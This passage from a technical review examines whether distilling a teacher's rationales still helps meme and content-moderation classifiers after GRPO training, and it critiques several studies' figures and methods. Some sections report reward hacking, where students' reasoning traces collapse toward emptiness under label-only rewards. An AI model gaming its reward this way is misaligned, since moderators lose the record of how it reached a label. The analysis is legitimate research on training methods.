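which gives 0.61 for a trace of 100 words and 0.14 for one of 50.

Suppose the post about the new neighbours is a meme's caption, and the student writes four outputs for it. All four have the right format and a 100-word explanation with a METEOR score of 0.5. They differ only in label and trace length.

| Label | Trace | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the trace-length score |
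|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful (correct) | 150 words | 0.94 | 1.21 | 1 |
| Hateful (correct) | 50 words | 0.85 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Not hateful (wrong) | 150 words | 0.59 | −0.73 | −1 |
| Not hateful (wrong) | 50 words | 0.50 | −1.21 | −1 |

When the reward includes the trace-length score, GRPO still reinforces the short correct output, but less than the long one. Without the score, the two correct outputs have the same advantage, so the reward doesn't stop the traces from shrinking.

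The reward weights don't reliably show what the student learns from a particular group of outputs. All four outputs have the right format, so the 0.35 for format raises every reward equally and disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. The same happens to the label's 0.35 if all four labels are correct. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the remaining differences, so two long traces and two short ones would have advantages of 1 and −1, as large as those for a right and a wrong label. Once the student labels a meme consistently, GRPO mostly adjusts the length and wording of its output for that meme.

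*GDPO* (2026) identifies another weakness of adding rewards together before normalising them. If one of two outputs earns 0 and the other earns 1, their advantages are the same as if they had earned 0 and 2. An output that meets two goals may therefore be reinforced no more than an output that meets one. *GDPO* proposes normalising each reward separately within the group and then adding the results.

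### Four starting points

The student was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an eight-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. Its developers had already trained it to reason before answering. Without further fine-tuning, it labelled 65.6 per cent of the hateful-meme test set correctly when it answered directly and 70.2 per cent when it reasoned first. The experiment therefore tests whether a teacher's rationales help a model that can already write its own, and the effect could be larger for a model without this ability.

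Hateful Memes has 8,500 training examples and 2,000 test examples, each labelled hateful or not hateful. The four labels in ArMeme are propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, and other. Kmainasi and colleagues started GRPO from the original model and from three versions of it that had been through a supervised warm-up:

- One version trained on labels and explanations.
- Another also trained on detailed labels, such as the group a meme attacks and the type of attack.
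- The last trained on all of these and on GPT-4.1's rationales.

Comparing the last two versions isolates the effect of the rationales. Even the version without rationales had learned from larger models, which wrote the reference explanations and produced the detailed labels for ArMeme.

Poor rationales are unlikely to explain a small effect. Kmainasi and colleagues had two vision-language models rate the rationales for qualities such as clarity and use of visible evidence, and the models' average scores were 4.6 and 4.4 out of 5. However, model judges can give inflated scores, and GPT-4.1 wrote the rationales with access to the correct labels.

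### Before and after RL

The table gives each score before and after GRPO. The "before" figures for the original model come from prompting it to reason before answering. Only the last row uses the trace-length reward.

| Warm-up | Hateful Memes, accuracy | Hateful Memes, macro-F1 | ArMeme, accuracy | ArMeme, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 → 76.8 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 63.1 → 70.9 | 0.28 → 0.33 |
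| Labels and explanations | 77.0 → 80.4 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 64.2 → 72.8 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Detailed labels added | 78.1 → 81.1 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 69.3 → 72.4 | 0.51 → 0.56 |
| Rationales added | 79.2 → 81.2 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 70.3 → 72.9 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| Rationales added, trace-length reward | 79.2 → 82.0 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 70.3 → 72.6 | 0.54 → 0.60 |

On Hateful Memes, the student trained on rationales labelled 22 more test memes correctly than its counterpart before RL, but only two more afterwards. A lead of two memes in 2,000 is too small to support Kmainasi and colleagues' claim that distilled reasoning and RL are complementary, which they base on this student having the best scores both before and after RL. The gains from RL also shrank as the warm-up got stronger, from 3.4 points to 3.0 to 2.0, whereas they would have grown if the two kinds of training compounded.

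Even the 1.1-point gain before RL may not come from the rationales. Kmainasi and colleagues started with the student already trained on detailed labels, then trained it with rationales for up to three more passes through the data. A fair control would have given the detailed-label student the same number of extra passes without rationales.

The scores converge even more on ArMeme, where the three warmed-up students were up to 6.1 points apart in accuracy before RL and at most 0.5 points apart afterwards. The student trained only on labels and explanations improved from 64.2 to 72.8 per cent, ending with one fewer test meme classified correctly than the student trained on rationales.

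However, the June paper is inconsistent about which student reached a macro-F1 of 0.58 without rationales. Its table gives this score to the student trained on labels and explanations, and gives 0.56 to the one with detailed labels. Its text gives 0.58 to the student with detailed labels. This affects how much of the rationales' benefit survived:

| Lead of the rationale-trained student on ArMeme | Before RL | After RL, as in the table | After RL, as in the text |
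|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, points | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.03 | 0.020 | −0.002 |

The table implies that about two thirds of the macro-F1 gain remained after RL, while the text implies that none did. Either way, one of the two students trained without rationales finished with a macro-F1 of 0.579, just above the 0.577 of the student trained with them.

The largest gain on ArMeme may also be partly due to a poor warm-up. Before RL, the student trained on labels and reference explanations produced explanations with a BERTScore of 0.61, hardly better than the original model's 0.60. Adding detailed labels raised the score to 0.73. If the simpler warm-up partly failed, more supervised training could also have produced some of the later improvement.

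Kmainasi and colleagues tested whether RL improved each student over its own warm-up by resampling the test memes 10,000 times and recalculating macro-F1. The gains were significant for every warmed-up student, with one exception on Hateful Memes, where the student trained on rationales and then with GRPO without the trace-length reward did not improve significantly (p = 0.12). They did not test whether students with different warm-ups still differed after RL. Each result also comes from a single training run, and resampling the test memes doesn't measure variation between runs, so the leads of 1.1 and 0.1 points could both change with another random seed.

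### Why the scores converge

During GRPO, all the students train on the same memes and receive the same reward for a correct label. A student that starts with more errors has more chances to improve. Penalising each student for drifting from its own warm-up should preserve some differences, but the penalty was evidently too weak to keep the students far apart.

RL also seems to work largely by making a student more consistent. Liu and colleagues at Meta found that RL raised a moderation model's accuracy on a single answer from 72 to 82 per cent. The share of items on which at least half of 32 answers were correct rose less, from 77 to 83 per cent. In mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* found that RL made the most common answer correct more often but did not improve the chance of finding at least one correct answer among many. If a student trained without rationales already reaches the correct label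 in some of its outputs, RL can make that label its usual answer. A student trained with rationales may therefore reach the label more often before RL but not after it.

The Meta results on training data fit this account too. RL added 5 to 15 points of recall at 90 per cent precision after a supervised warm-up on thousands of examples, but less after a warm-up on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues think a long warm-up entrenches the model's habits and leaves it less able to explore other ways of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that RL had fewer errors left to correct. The accuracy scores from the meme experiments aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

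A shared limit could have the same effect. Some memes have doubtful labels, and others depend on image details the model misses, so students with different warm-ups may all stop near the same score. Some of the catching up may also come from extra training rather than from RL itself. The June paper reports five passes through the data for GRPO, and no student received a comparable amount of additional supervised training instead.

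### RL without warm-up

The original model reached 70.9 per cent accuracy on ArMeme with RL alone, higher than any student that had only a supervised warm-up. But its macro-F1 was 0.33, while the best of those students reached 0.54. The model's F1 scores for the four classes add up to about 1.33, so if the score for "not propaganda" was around 0.8, the other three averaged less than 0.2.

The reward makes this outcome likely. About two thirds of the test memes are not propaganda, so if the training set is similar, a student can earn the label reward most of the time by always answering "not propaganda". A correct answer on a rare class earns no extra reward.

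GRPO also can't reinforce a label that the student never writes. If the student gives the correct rare label in 2 per cent of its outputs, a group of 16 has a 28 per cent chance of including it at least once. At 20 per cent, the chance is 97 per cent. When the label never appears, all 16 outputs get the same label score, so the student learns nothing about its mistake from that group. The sampling settings make this worse because they exclude the least probable words. If the student gives "not propaganda" a probability of at least 85 per cent after a trace, it won't write any other label there. Supervised training avoids the problem by showing the student the correct label.

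Kmainasi and colleagues blame the difficulty of learning the output format and the task at once. On ArMeme, format is probably the smaller problem, because RL without warm-up produced explanations closer to the references than the weakest warmed-up student did before RL. Recognising the rare classes seems to have been harder.

RL without warm-up did much better on Hateful Memes, where more than a third of the memes are hateful. Its accuracy of 76.8 per cent almost matched the 77.0 per cent from supervised training on labels and explanations. On Meta's three moderation tasks, all with two labels, Liu and colleagues found that RL alone on a few hundred examples often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands. A warm-up therefore isn't always necessary, but it matters more when the model rarely produces some of the labels by itself. The ArMeme results also show that the warm-up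 can work without rationales.

### Shrinking traces

A student trained to write out a teacher's reasoning may stop doing so during RL. On Hateful Memes, Kmainasi and colleagues found that the rationale-trained student's outputs became much shorter as its reward rose. On ArMeme, outputs became shorter from every starting point unless the reward included trace length. These measurements cover the whole output, but a separate reward kept explanations near 100 words, so most of the lost text probably came from the reasoning traces, some of which became nearly empty.

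The March paper describes this collapse in the student trained on rationales, while the June paper concludes that a warm-up with rationales partly prevents it, especially on ArMeme. Both could be true, since a student that begins with long traces can lose more of their length than other students do and may still end up with longer ones.

Kmainasi and colleagues call the shortening *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't want. Liu and colleagues use the same term for a similar result at Meta, where a reward based only on the final label reduced explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The original GRPO formula can add to the effect because it averages over the tokens in each output, so each token in a short correct output is reinforced more strongly than a token in a long one.

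A shorter reasoning trace may be an improvement if the trace's purpose is to find the correct label. The rationale-trained student became more accurate on Hateful Memes while its outputs shrank. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) found the same shortening when RL trained models to tell visually similar categories apart. It also used a reward to vary the length of the reasoning, and accuracy fell as the traces grew longer. In *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), length-based rewards changed the traces a lot but accuracy only a little.

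These results suggest that much of the lost text wasn't helping the models choose an answer. The loss matters more if a moderator needs the trace as a record of how the model reached its label. If the reward doesn't score the trace, it doesn't train the student to keep that record.

Adding the trace-length reward stopped the collapse. On Hateful Memes, accuracy rose from 81.2 to 82.0 per cent, a difference of 16 memes. On ArMeme, macro-F1 rose from 0.577 to 0.597 while accuracy fell by 0.3 points. It is unclear whether the teacher's reasoning helps after RL, even when the student keeps writing it, because Kmainasi and colleagues tried the trace-length reward only on the student trained on rationales. A student trained without them might have gained just as much from writing longer traces of its own.

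The comparison on Hateful Memes may have another flaw. The two papers report identical results for every run without the trace-length reward, but different settings. The March paper gives weights of 0.5 for format, 0.4 for the label and 0.05 each for METEOR and explanation length, with a drift penalty of 0.04. If these are the same runs and the March settings are correct, the run that reached 82.0 per cent differed from them in every reward weight, so the gain can't be attributed to the trace-length reward alone.

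Trace length is also a weak measure of quality, because 150 words of padding would earn the full score. Liu and colleagues at Meta added a *rubric reward*, which uses a judge model or human annotations to assess whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly. The figures are F1 scores on one moderation task.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
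| Trace length added | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Rubric added | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Rewarding the content of the reasoning helped both models, while rewarding length helped only one. The uncertainty is large, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.71 for the best score, but the pattern makes sense because a rubric, unlike a word count, can distinguish a relevant observation about the neighbours' origin from filler.

### Explanations after RL

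The reward included METEOR but not BERTScore, the other measure of similarity to the references. A student can therefore improve its METEOR score by matching the references' wording, without explaining the meme any better. BERTScore is a somewhat more independent check, although it depends on the same references.

| Warm-up | Hateful Memes, BERTScore | Hateful Memes, METEOR | ArMeme, BERTScore | ArMeme, METEOR |
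|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.20 → 0.47 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.17 → 0.42 |
| Labels and explanations | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.35 → 0.44 |
| Detailed labels added | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.48 → 0.52 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.43 → 0.44 |
| Rationales added | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.43 → 0.44 |

On Hateful Memes, RL raised METEOR, which was part of the reward, by 0.02 to 0.04 for the three warmed-up students. BERTScore, which was not part of the reward, stayed the same for two of them and fell slightly for the third. The difference was clearer without warm-up, where RL brought METEOR to within 0.01 of its score from supervised training on explanations but left BERTScore 0.04 below its own.

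Rationales made little difference to either score. Before RL on Hateful Memes, they added 0.01 to BERTScore and 0.02 to METEOR. After RL, the METEOR gain was gone and the BERTScore gain was still 0.01. On ArMeme, they produced no gain at two decimal places before or after RL. Kmainasi and colleagues cite the BERTScore of 0.78 on Hateful Memes as a sign that rationales improve explanations, but rounding alone could account for a lead of 0.01. On ArMeme, the highest BERTScore after RL without the trace-length reward, 0.742, came from a student trained without rationales.

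### Label-only classifiers and unlabelled memes

Kmainasi and colleagues also trained classifiers that output only a label. These are the experiment's closest match to a label-only baseline, though none received RL. On Hateful Memes, a classifier built on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model closely related to the student, reached 78.0 per cent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.77. The best student after RL reached 82.0 per cent and 0.80.

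On ArMeme, the same kind of classifier reached 76.6 per cent, four points above the best student trained with rationales and the trace-length reward, and their macro-F1 scores were almost equal (0.594 and 0.597). The longer training therefore brought no clear benefit on this task for an operator who needs only labels, though the student also provides an explanation, which the classifier can't.

In a final stage, Kmainasi and colleagues continued RL on 2,000 unlabelled memes for each task. They chose memes for which the student had given conflicting answers, had it write 16 new outputs for each, and rewarded the outputs whose label matched the one given by more than half of them. On ArMeme, macro-F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.612, a marginally significant gain (p = 0.047), and the student found slightly more of the memes in each rare class.

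The same method made the hateful-meme student worse at detecting hateful memes. The share it caught fell from 72.9 to 64.4 per cent, which means it missed about 64 more of the 750 in the test set. Accuracy barely changed, from 82.0 to 81.8 per cent, largely because the student also wrongly flagged fewer harmless memes. The majority vote rewards the student for matching its own most common answer, so a slight bias towards "not hateful" can grow with each round of training. The unlabelled memes also came from other datasets, whereas those for ArMeme came from similar sources to its training data. Both runs began with a student trained on rationales, so they don't show whether rationales made this stage more or less reliable.

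## Do other classifiers trained in both stages show the same pattern?

Other classifiers only partly show the pattern that Kmainasi and colleagues found on hateful memes, where training on a teacher's rationales gave an accuracy advantage that almost disappeared after RL. In a study of contracts, peer reviews and hospital records, the advantage from better rationales also shrank after RL, but most of it remained on one of the three tasks. In another study of hateful memes, human-written reasons gave no clear advantage over detailed labels before or after RL.

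To measure how RL changes the effect of rationales, researchers need to train two copies of the same student, one with rationales and one without, and test both before and after the same RL. If only the student trained on rationales goes on to RL, its final score doesn't show what the rationales contributed. Few studies include all four tests, since most researchers were trying to build a good classifier and tested only the parts they had added.

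### Rationales written with a rulebook

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a text classifier called EXTC, built in three stages. In the first, language models used labelled examples to write a rulebook of at most eight rules for each task. One rule predicts readmission for a cancer patient who goes home while the disease is unstable, unless the patient is stable and has not started treatment.

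The teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, then read the rulebook with each document and wrote its reasoning and a label. It had up to four attempts, and the researchers kept the first one with the correct label. A four-billion-parameter student model trained on the kept attempts without seeing the rulebook. The last stage was a version of GRPO that rewarded only correct labels.

Zhou and colleagues tested the rulebook's effect by repeating the training with rationales that the same teacher wrote without it. For the evidence score in the table, a fact-checking model estimates how well the student's reasoning follows from reference evidence, such as the contract clause that settles the question. Each cell gives the score before and after RL.

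| Task | Teacher's rationales | Macro-F1 | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | With rulebook | 0.817 → 0.851 | 0.578 → 0.599 |
| Contracts | Without rulebook | 0.798 → 0.846 | 0.563 → 0.563 |
| Peer reviews | With rulebook | 0.821 → 0.825 | 0.196 → 0.217 |
| Peer reviews | Without rulebook | 0.803 → 0.817 | 0.163 → 0.177 |
| Hospital readmission | With rulebook | 0.620 → 0.652 | 0.057 → 0.057 |
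| Hospital readmission | Without rulebook | 0.567 → 0.607 | 0.046 → 0.049 |

After RL, the rulebook's lead in macro-F1 fell from 0.019 to 0.005 on contracts and from 0.018 to 0.008 on peer reviews, but only from 0.053 to 0.045 on hospital readmission. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the advantage persists, and the rulebook does still lead on all three tasks. But they trained each student with a single random seed, and a lead of 0.008 on peer reviews is about five of the 655 test papers.

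The lead in evidence scores grew on contracts and peer reviews, while the lead in macro-F1 shrank. This is consistent with the RL reward, which pushed both students towards the same labels but did not directly target how well their reasoning matched the evidence. A teacher's influence on a student's written reasoning may therefore last longer than its influence on the labels.

The number of examples that RL could learn from may explain why the labels converged more on some tasks. Before RL, the researchers sampled eight outputs from the student for each training example. On contracts, all eight were correct for 75.8 per cent of examples and all eight were wrong for 5.3 per cent. GRPO cannot learn from either group. On hospital readmission, all eight were wrong for 14.6 per cent of examples. More of the student's errors there were ones RL could not correct, so more of the benefit of a better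 warm-up could remain after RL. Three tasks are too few to confirm this.

Zhou and colleagues' version of GRPO skips examples on which all outputs earn the same reward and samples equally from each class. Without the class balancing, the readmission student predicted readmission for only 6 per cent of patients, when the true rate was 22 per cent, and its macro-F1 fell to 0.586. Its evidence score rose to 0.080 even though it classified patients less well, apparently because a prediction of no readmission is easier to support. RL without warm-up led to a similar neglect of rare classes on Arabic memes.

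Both students in the rulebook comparison trained on rationales, so it tests whether better rationales help, not whether rationales help at all. The study also includes a label-only classifier built on the same model. Its macro-F1 was 0.847 on contracts, 0.825 on peer reviews and 0.630 on readmission, all higher than the rationale-trained student's scores before RL. After RL, the rationale-trained student led by 0.004 on contracts and 0.022 on readmission, and tied on peer reviews. The label-only classifier had no RL, so these small leads could come entirely from RL.

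### Human reasons and detailed labels

*ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared several warm-ups for detecting hateful memes. The aim was to improve *explain-then-detect* models, which write their reasons before the label, because they usually scored below models that gave the label directly. The table shows macro-F1 (0 to 100) for a seven-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on three meme datasets.

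| Training and output | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on labels, label only | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| SFT on labels, reasons first | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| SFT on labels, then GRPO, reasons first | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| ExPO-HM, reasons first | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

The deficit on Hateful Memes was much larger with a three-billion-parameter student, which scored 62.3 after SFT and 63.4 after GRPO, against 71.9 for direct labelling. However, the SFT students had trained only on labels, and the researchers prompted them to explain first only at test time, so their low scores don't show that training on rationales is harmful. Mei and colleagues did try SFT on the student's own reasoning, using examples that led to the correct label, but it worked less well than SFT on labels.

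ExPO-HM combines a new warm-up with two changes to RL. In the warm-up, the student's prompt includes a *policy manual* that describes each type of attack and each group a meme can target. The student learns to output the correct categories without any reasoning. To see how much the warm-up mattered, Mei and colleagues trained five versions of the seven-billion-parameter student with the same RL. The explanation score is a judge model's rating, out of 10, of how well the student's reasons match human-written ones.

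| Warm-up | Hateful or not, F1 | Type of attack, F1 | Target group, F1 | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 → 73.3 | 44.7 → 69.3 | 64.5 → 72.1 | 5.0 → 5.2 |
| Hateful-or-not labels | 74.1 → 73.5 | 58.2 → 66.8 | 69.4 → 70.1 | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Human-written reasons | 72.2 → 79.2 | 51.6 → 72.3 | 63.1 → 73.2 | 5.0 → 5.7 |
| Detailed labels | 72.5 → 78.9 | 58.4 → 73.4 | 67.7 → 73.4 | 4.9 → 5.6 |
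| Detailed labels with policy manual | 74.3 → 81.1 | 64.6 → 75.6 | 68.8 → 77.2 | 5.0 → 6.2 |

These results contradict the pattern in Kmainasi and colleagues' experiments less than they first appear to. The student trained on human-written reasons started 1.9 points behind the one trained on hateful-or-not labels and finished 5.7 points ahead, so the benefit of reasons appeared only after RL. But the student trained on detailed labels did almost as well, and its explanation score was only 0.1 lower. Information about who a meme attacks and how probably prepared both students for RL, and a detailed label conveys that information in a few words.

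The RL stage also favoured the students that had already seen detailed labels, since its first half trained only on those labels and they were new to the student with the hateful-or-not warm-up. Kmainasi and colleagues gave detailed labels to both of the students they compared, so their result is best compared with the 0.3-point difference between reasons and detailed labels here. By that comparison, reasons added little after RL in both studies.

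People wrote the reasons in this experiment, and Mei and colleagues think human-written text fits the student poorly because it differs from what the student would write itself. A teacher model's rationales might work better or worse. The experiment can separate the effect of written reasons from that of RL, but it doesn't test distillation.

### Rewarding a confident, correct answer

Mei and colleagues added a reward for explanations that leave the student sure of the correct label. It uses *conditional decision entropy*, which measures how uncertain the student is about its decision once it has written an explanation:

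$$H(d \mid e, x) = -\sum_{d} \pi_\theta(d \mid e, x)\,\log \pi_\theta(d \mid e, x)$$

Here $x$ is the meme, $e$ is the explanation, $d$ is a possible decision, and $\pi_\theta(d \mid e, x)$ is the probability the student gives to $d$. To report the measure for a whole test set, the researchers sample 16 explanations per meme and average the results.

Suppose the student has explained why the post about the new neighbours attacks people for their origin. If it then gives "hateful" a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.06. At 0.5 it is 0.69, the highest value possible with two labels. The reward depends on both the entropy and whether the answer is correct:

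| Probability of the chosen label | Entropy | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.20 |

A correct label earns a separate reward of 1, so the student can't gain by giving wrong answers hesitantly. The other change to RL is a *curriculum*, which starts training with detailed labels and then mixes them equally with hateful-or-not labels. The researchers added the parts one at a time on Hateful Memes.

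| Version | Hateful or not, F1 | Type of attack, F1 | Target group, F1 | Explanation score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed-label warm-up, ordinary GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| Policy manual added | 75.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| Curriculum added | 78.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
| Entropy reward added | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

The policy manual helped most in classifying the type of attack, while the curriculum and the entropy reward produced most of the gain on the hateful-or-not label. The curriculum also made responses longer, averaging 52 tokens on the hateful-or-not task compared with 28 under standard GRPO. A more detailed task may therefore counter some of the shortening of responses that Kmainasi and colleagues saw, without a reward for length.

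Mei and colleagues propose the entropy as a stand-in for the quality of reasoning. Across 60 results from different set-ups and random seeds, it correlated at −0.78 with the judge model's explanation scores. Training methods that lowered the entropy therefore also tended to improve the explanations, but a lower-entropy explanation of a particular meme isn't necessarily better. As with simulatability, an explanation can score well on entropy just by stating the label. The entropy may also have been low before the student wrote the explanation, so a better measure would compare the entropy with and without it.

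Low entropy also does little to help a moderator find doubtful cases. Under ordinary GRPO, average entropy was 0.278 for correct answers and 0.226 for wrong ones, so the student was slightly more certain when it was wrong. With ExPO-HM, the student was more certain when it was correct, with averages of 0.019 for correct answers and 0.048 for wrong ones. But with two labels, an entropy of 0.048 means the student gives one of them a probability of about 99 per cent, so most wrong answers still look certain. The researchers do report better calibration than with ordinary GRPO.

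People also found ExPO-HM's explanations somewhat more useful than those from ordinary GRPO. Three annotators rated how well each explanation helped them understand the label, and the average was 2.2 out of 4 for ExPO-HM and 1.6 for ordinary GRPO.

### Learning to use the explanation

Explain-then-detect students performed weakly, possibly because SFT teaches a model to write reasons without teaching it to use them. *YuFeng-XGuard*, the guard whose rules operators can change, provides some evidence. Large teacher models wrote an explanation for each training example, and SFT taught the student to give a risk category before the explanation. In one experiment, the researchers trained a version on two million examples, continued with GRPO on the same data, and tested it in both orders before and after RL. The figures are F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

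| Test | SFT, label first | SFT, explanation first | GRPO, label first | GRPO, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 78.54 | 78.39 | 79.75 | 79.84 |
| Chatbot responses | 80.63 | 78.34 | 80.58 | 80.89 |
| Requests in many languages | 76.25 | 74.19 | 76.46 | 79.34 |
| Average of all eight tests | 79.32 | 77.96 | 79.69 | 80.19 |

Explaining before giving the label lowered the score on all eight tests after SFT but raised it on six of them after GRPO. GRPO raised the average by 2.2 points when the model explained first and by 0.4 points when it gave the label first.

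RL may have taught the student to use its own reasoning. The reward depended only on the label and the format, so explanations that led to correct labels became more likely, and the student could learn to follow them. SFT doesn't train this skill when the label comes first, because the student never has to predict a label from an explanation.

RL may instead have given the student practice in an unfamiliar format, since SFT had taught only the label-first order. A version with explanations first in its SFT data would help test this. If that version also improved much more when it explained first, practice with the format couldn't be the whole reason.

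The experiment measures the value of writing an explanation before the label. It can't show what the teacher's explanations contributed either, because every version was trained on them. The developers left RL out of the released model because they wanted a label from the first token, and RL barely improved the label-first scores.

### RL without a teacher's reasoning

If RL can teach a student to use its own reasoning, a teacher's rationales may be unnecessary. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, tested this with a guard for text and images that also describes risks missing from its list of categories. They ran RL from three starting points:

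- The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which produced traces averaging 52 tokens after RL.
- The same model after a warm-up on 2,000 reasoning traces from GPT-4o, which averaged 114 tokens.
- VLAA-Thinker, a reasoning model derived from the same base, which averaged 66 tokens.

None of them was best overall on the five evaluation tasks. The warm-up on GPT-4o's reasoning more than doubled the length of the traces but did not consistently improve performance. Yu and colleagues see this as an argument for RL alone, which gave similar results while generating less text.

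Their result fits the convergence in the meme experiments, but they don't report how the students differed before RL, so the warm-up may never have given an advantage for RL to remove. They also didn't train a student with a label-only warm-up of the same size. The 2,000 traces cover only about 2 per cent of their 87,000 examples, and a larger set could have had more effect.

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 2,000 chest X-ray reports for 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture, and trained three small models on these labels with the reasoning field left empty. They then trained the models with GRPO on the same reports. The reward was 80 per cent label accuracy and 20 per cent format. An output received no format reward if its reasoning was empty or only repeated the list of findings.

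RL improved micro-F1, which pools all the findings before calculating F1, in eight of nine combinations of model and test set. The largest gain was from about 0.64 to 0.73, for Qwen2.5-3B on reports from the MIMIC collection. The gold-standard test sets had only 50 or 100 reports each.

The researchers also measured *reasoning recall*, the share of the true findings that the model's reasoning mentions. These are the results on the MIMIC reports:

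| Model | Before training | After SFT on labels | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.435 | 0.456 | 0.725 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.171 | 0.000 | 0.647 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.400 | 0.715 | 0.714 |

Wei and colleagues describe GRPO as repairing reasoning that SFT had damaged. This fits Llama, which after SFT only reproduced the list of findings. But Qwen and Phi-3 had higher reasoning recall after SFT than before any training, on all three test sets. Reasoning recall depends partly on classification, since a model that detects more findings has more of them to mention, and a mention counts even if the reasoning is poor.

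Two radiologists compared the reasoning from before and after RL on 50 reports. Both preferred the reasoning after RL more often, one by 30 reports to 17 and the other by 18 to 11, but neither margin is large enough to rule out chance.

Wei and colleagues also replaced GRPO with further SFT on 200 of GPT-4o's rationales. On the MIMIC and NIH test sets, GRPO gave better micro-F1 in four of six comparisons, while SFT on the rationales gave better reasoning recall in all six. (The paper prints the same confidence intervals for both measures on the remaining test set, so at least one set of intervals is probably wrong.) The models thus mentioned more of the relevant findings after SFT on 200 rationales than after RL on ten times as many reports. No model was trained on the rationales and then with GRPO, so the study can't show whether the benefit of rationales survives RL.

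### A gain before RL with no control after it

*GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), the guard for text and images that Na compared with a label-only one, has the opposite gap. Liu, Zhai and colleagues collected 123,000 examples and had GPT-4o write rationales for them with the correct labels in its prompt. At both three and seven billion parameters, students trained on the rationales did better than students trained on the same kinds of data without them. Only the students trained on rationales went on to RL.

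The RL stage used about 12,000 examples, drawn from cases that the student had got wrong in all four attempts. Some examples combined two cases to hide harmful content among harmless content. GRPO's clipping limit started wide and tightened during training. Removing the combined examples, the changing limit or the length part of the reward lowered performance. These ablations show that these parts of the RL stage helped, but not how a label-only student would have done with the same RL.

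The length part of the reward differs from the one that stopped the traces from collapsing in the meme experiments. For an output with the right format, the reward is

$$R = \frac{s - 1}{\min(\ell, \beta)^2}$$

where $s$ is the share of the two verdicts that are correct, on the request and on the response. The trace length $\ell$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a cap. If both verdicts are correct, the reward is 0 at any length. If one is wrong, the reward is −2 for a trace of half the maximum length and −0.5 for one of full length. Length therefore matters only when the student makes a mistake, whereas Kmainasi and colleagues rewarded longer traces even when the label was right.

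The seven-billion-parameter guard's outputs grew longer during training with this reward. Setting the cap to one sixth reduced their average length from 208 to 180 tokens, and the average F1 fell from 78.3 to 77.2. Some of the longer reasoning may have helped, but the difference in F1 is small, and one run of each version isn't enough to establish that.

### Effects before and after RL

The table gives the difference from each baseline. Only Zhou et al. and Mei et al. vary the written reasons and test the students both before and after the same RL, so only these two studies can separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of RL. The figures for *YuFeng-XGuard* measure the effect of changing the output order.

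| Study | Task | Source of the reasoning | Baseline | Effect before RL | Effect after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Contracts | GPT-4.1 mini with a rulebook | Same teacher, no rulebook | +0.019 macro-F1 | +0.005 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Peer reviews | GPT-4.1 mini with a rulebook | Same teacher, no rulebook | +0.018 macro-F1 | +0.008 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hospital readmission | GPT-4.1 mini with a rulebook | Same teacher, no rulebook | +0.053 macro-F1 | +0.045 |
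| Mei and colleagues | Hateful memes | People | Hateful-or-not labels | −1.9 points | +5.7 points |
| Mei and colleagues | Hateful memes | People | Detailed labels | −0.3 points | +0.3 points |
| *YuFeng-XGuard* | Harmful requests and responses | Large models such as DeepSeek-R1 | Same model, label first | −1.4 points | +0.5 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Harmful text and images | GPT-4o | RL without warm-up | Not reported | No clear winner |
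| Wei and colleagues | Chest X-ray reports | GPT-4o | GRPO in place of rationales | Better reasoning recall, mostly lower F1 | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | Harmful text and images | GPT-4o | Labels only | Higher F1 | Not tested |

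## Does a more accurate distilled model end up more accurate after reinforcement learning?

If one distilled model is more accurate than another before RL, it often stays ahead afterwards, but its lead can vanish or reverse. Researchers have varied the warm-up far more in mathematics than in classification, partly because a program can check the answers. In their experiments, training on more rationales usually raised accuracy both before and after RL. Training for too long on the same rationales could raise accuracy before RL but lower it afterwards.

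### Repeating the same rationales

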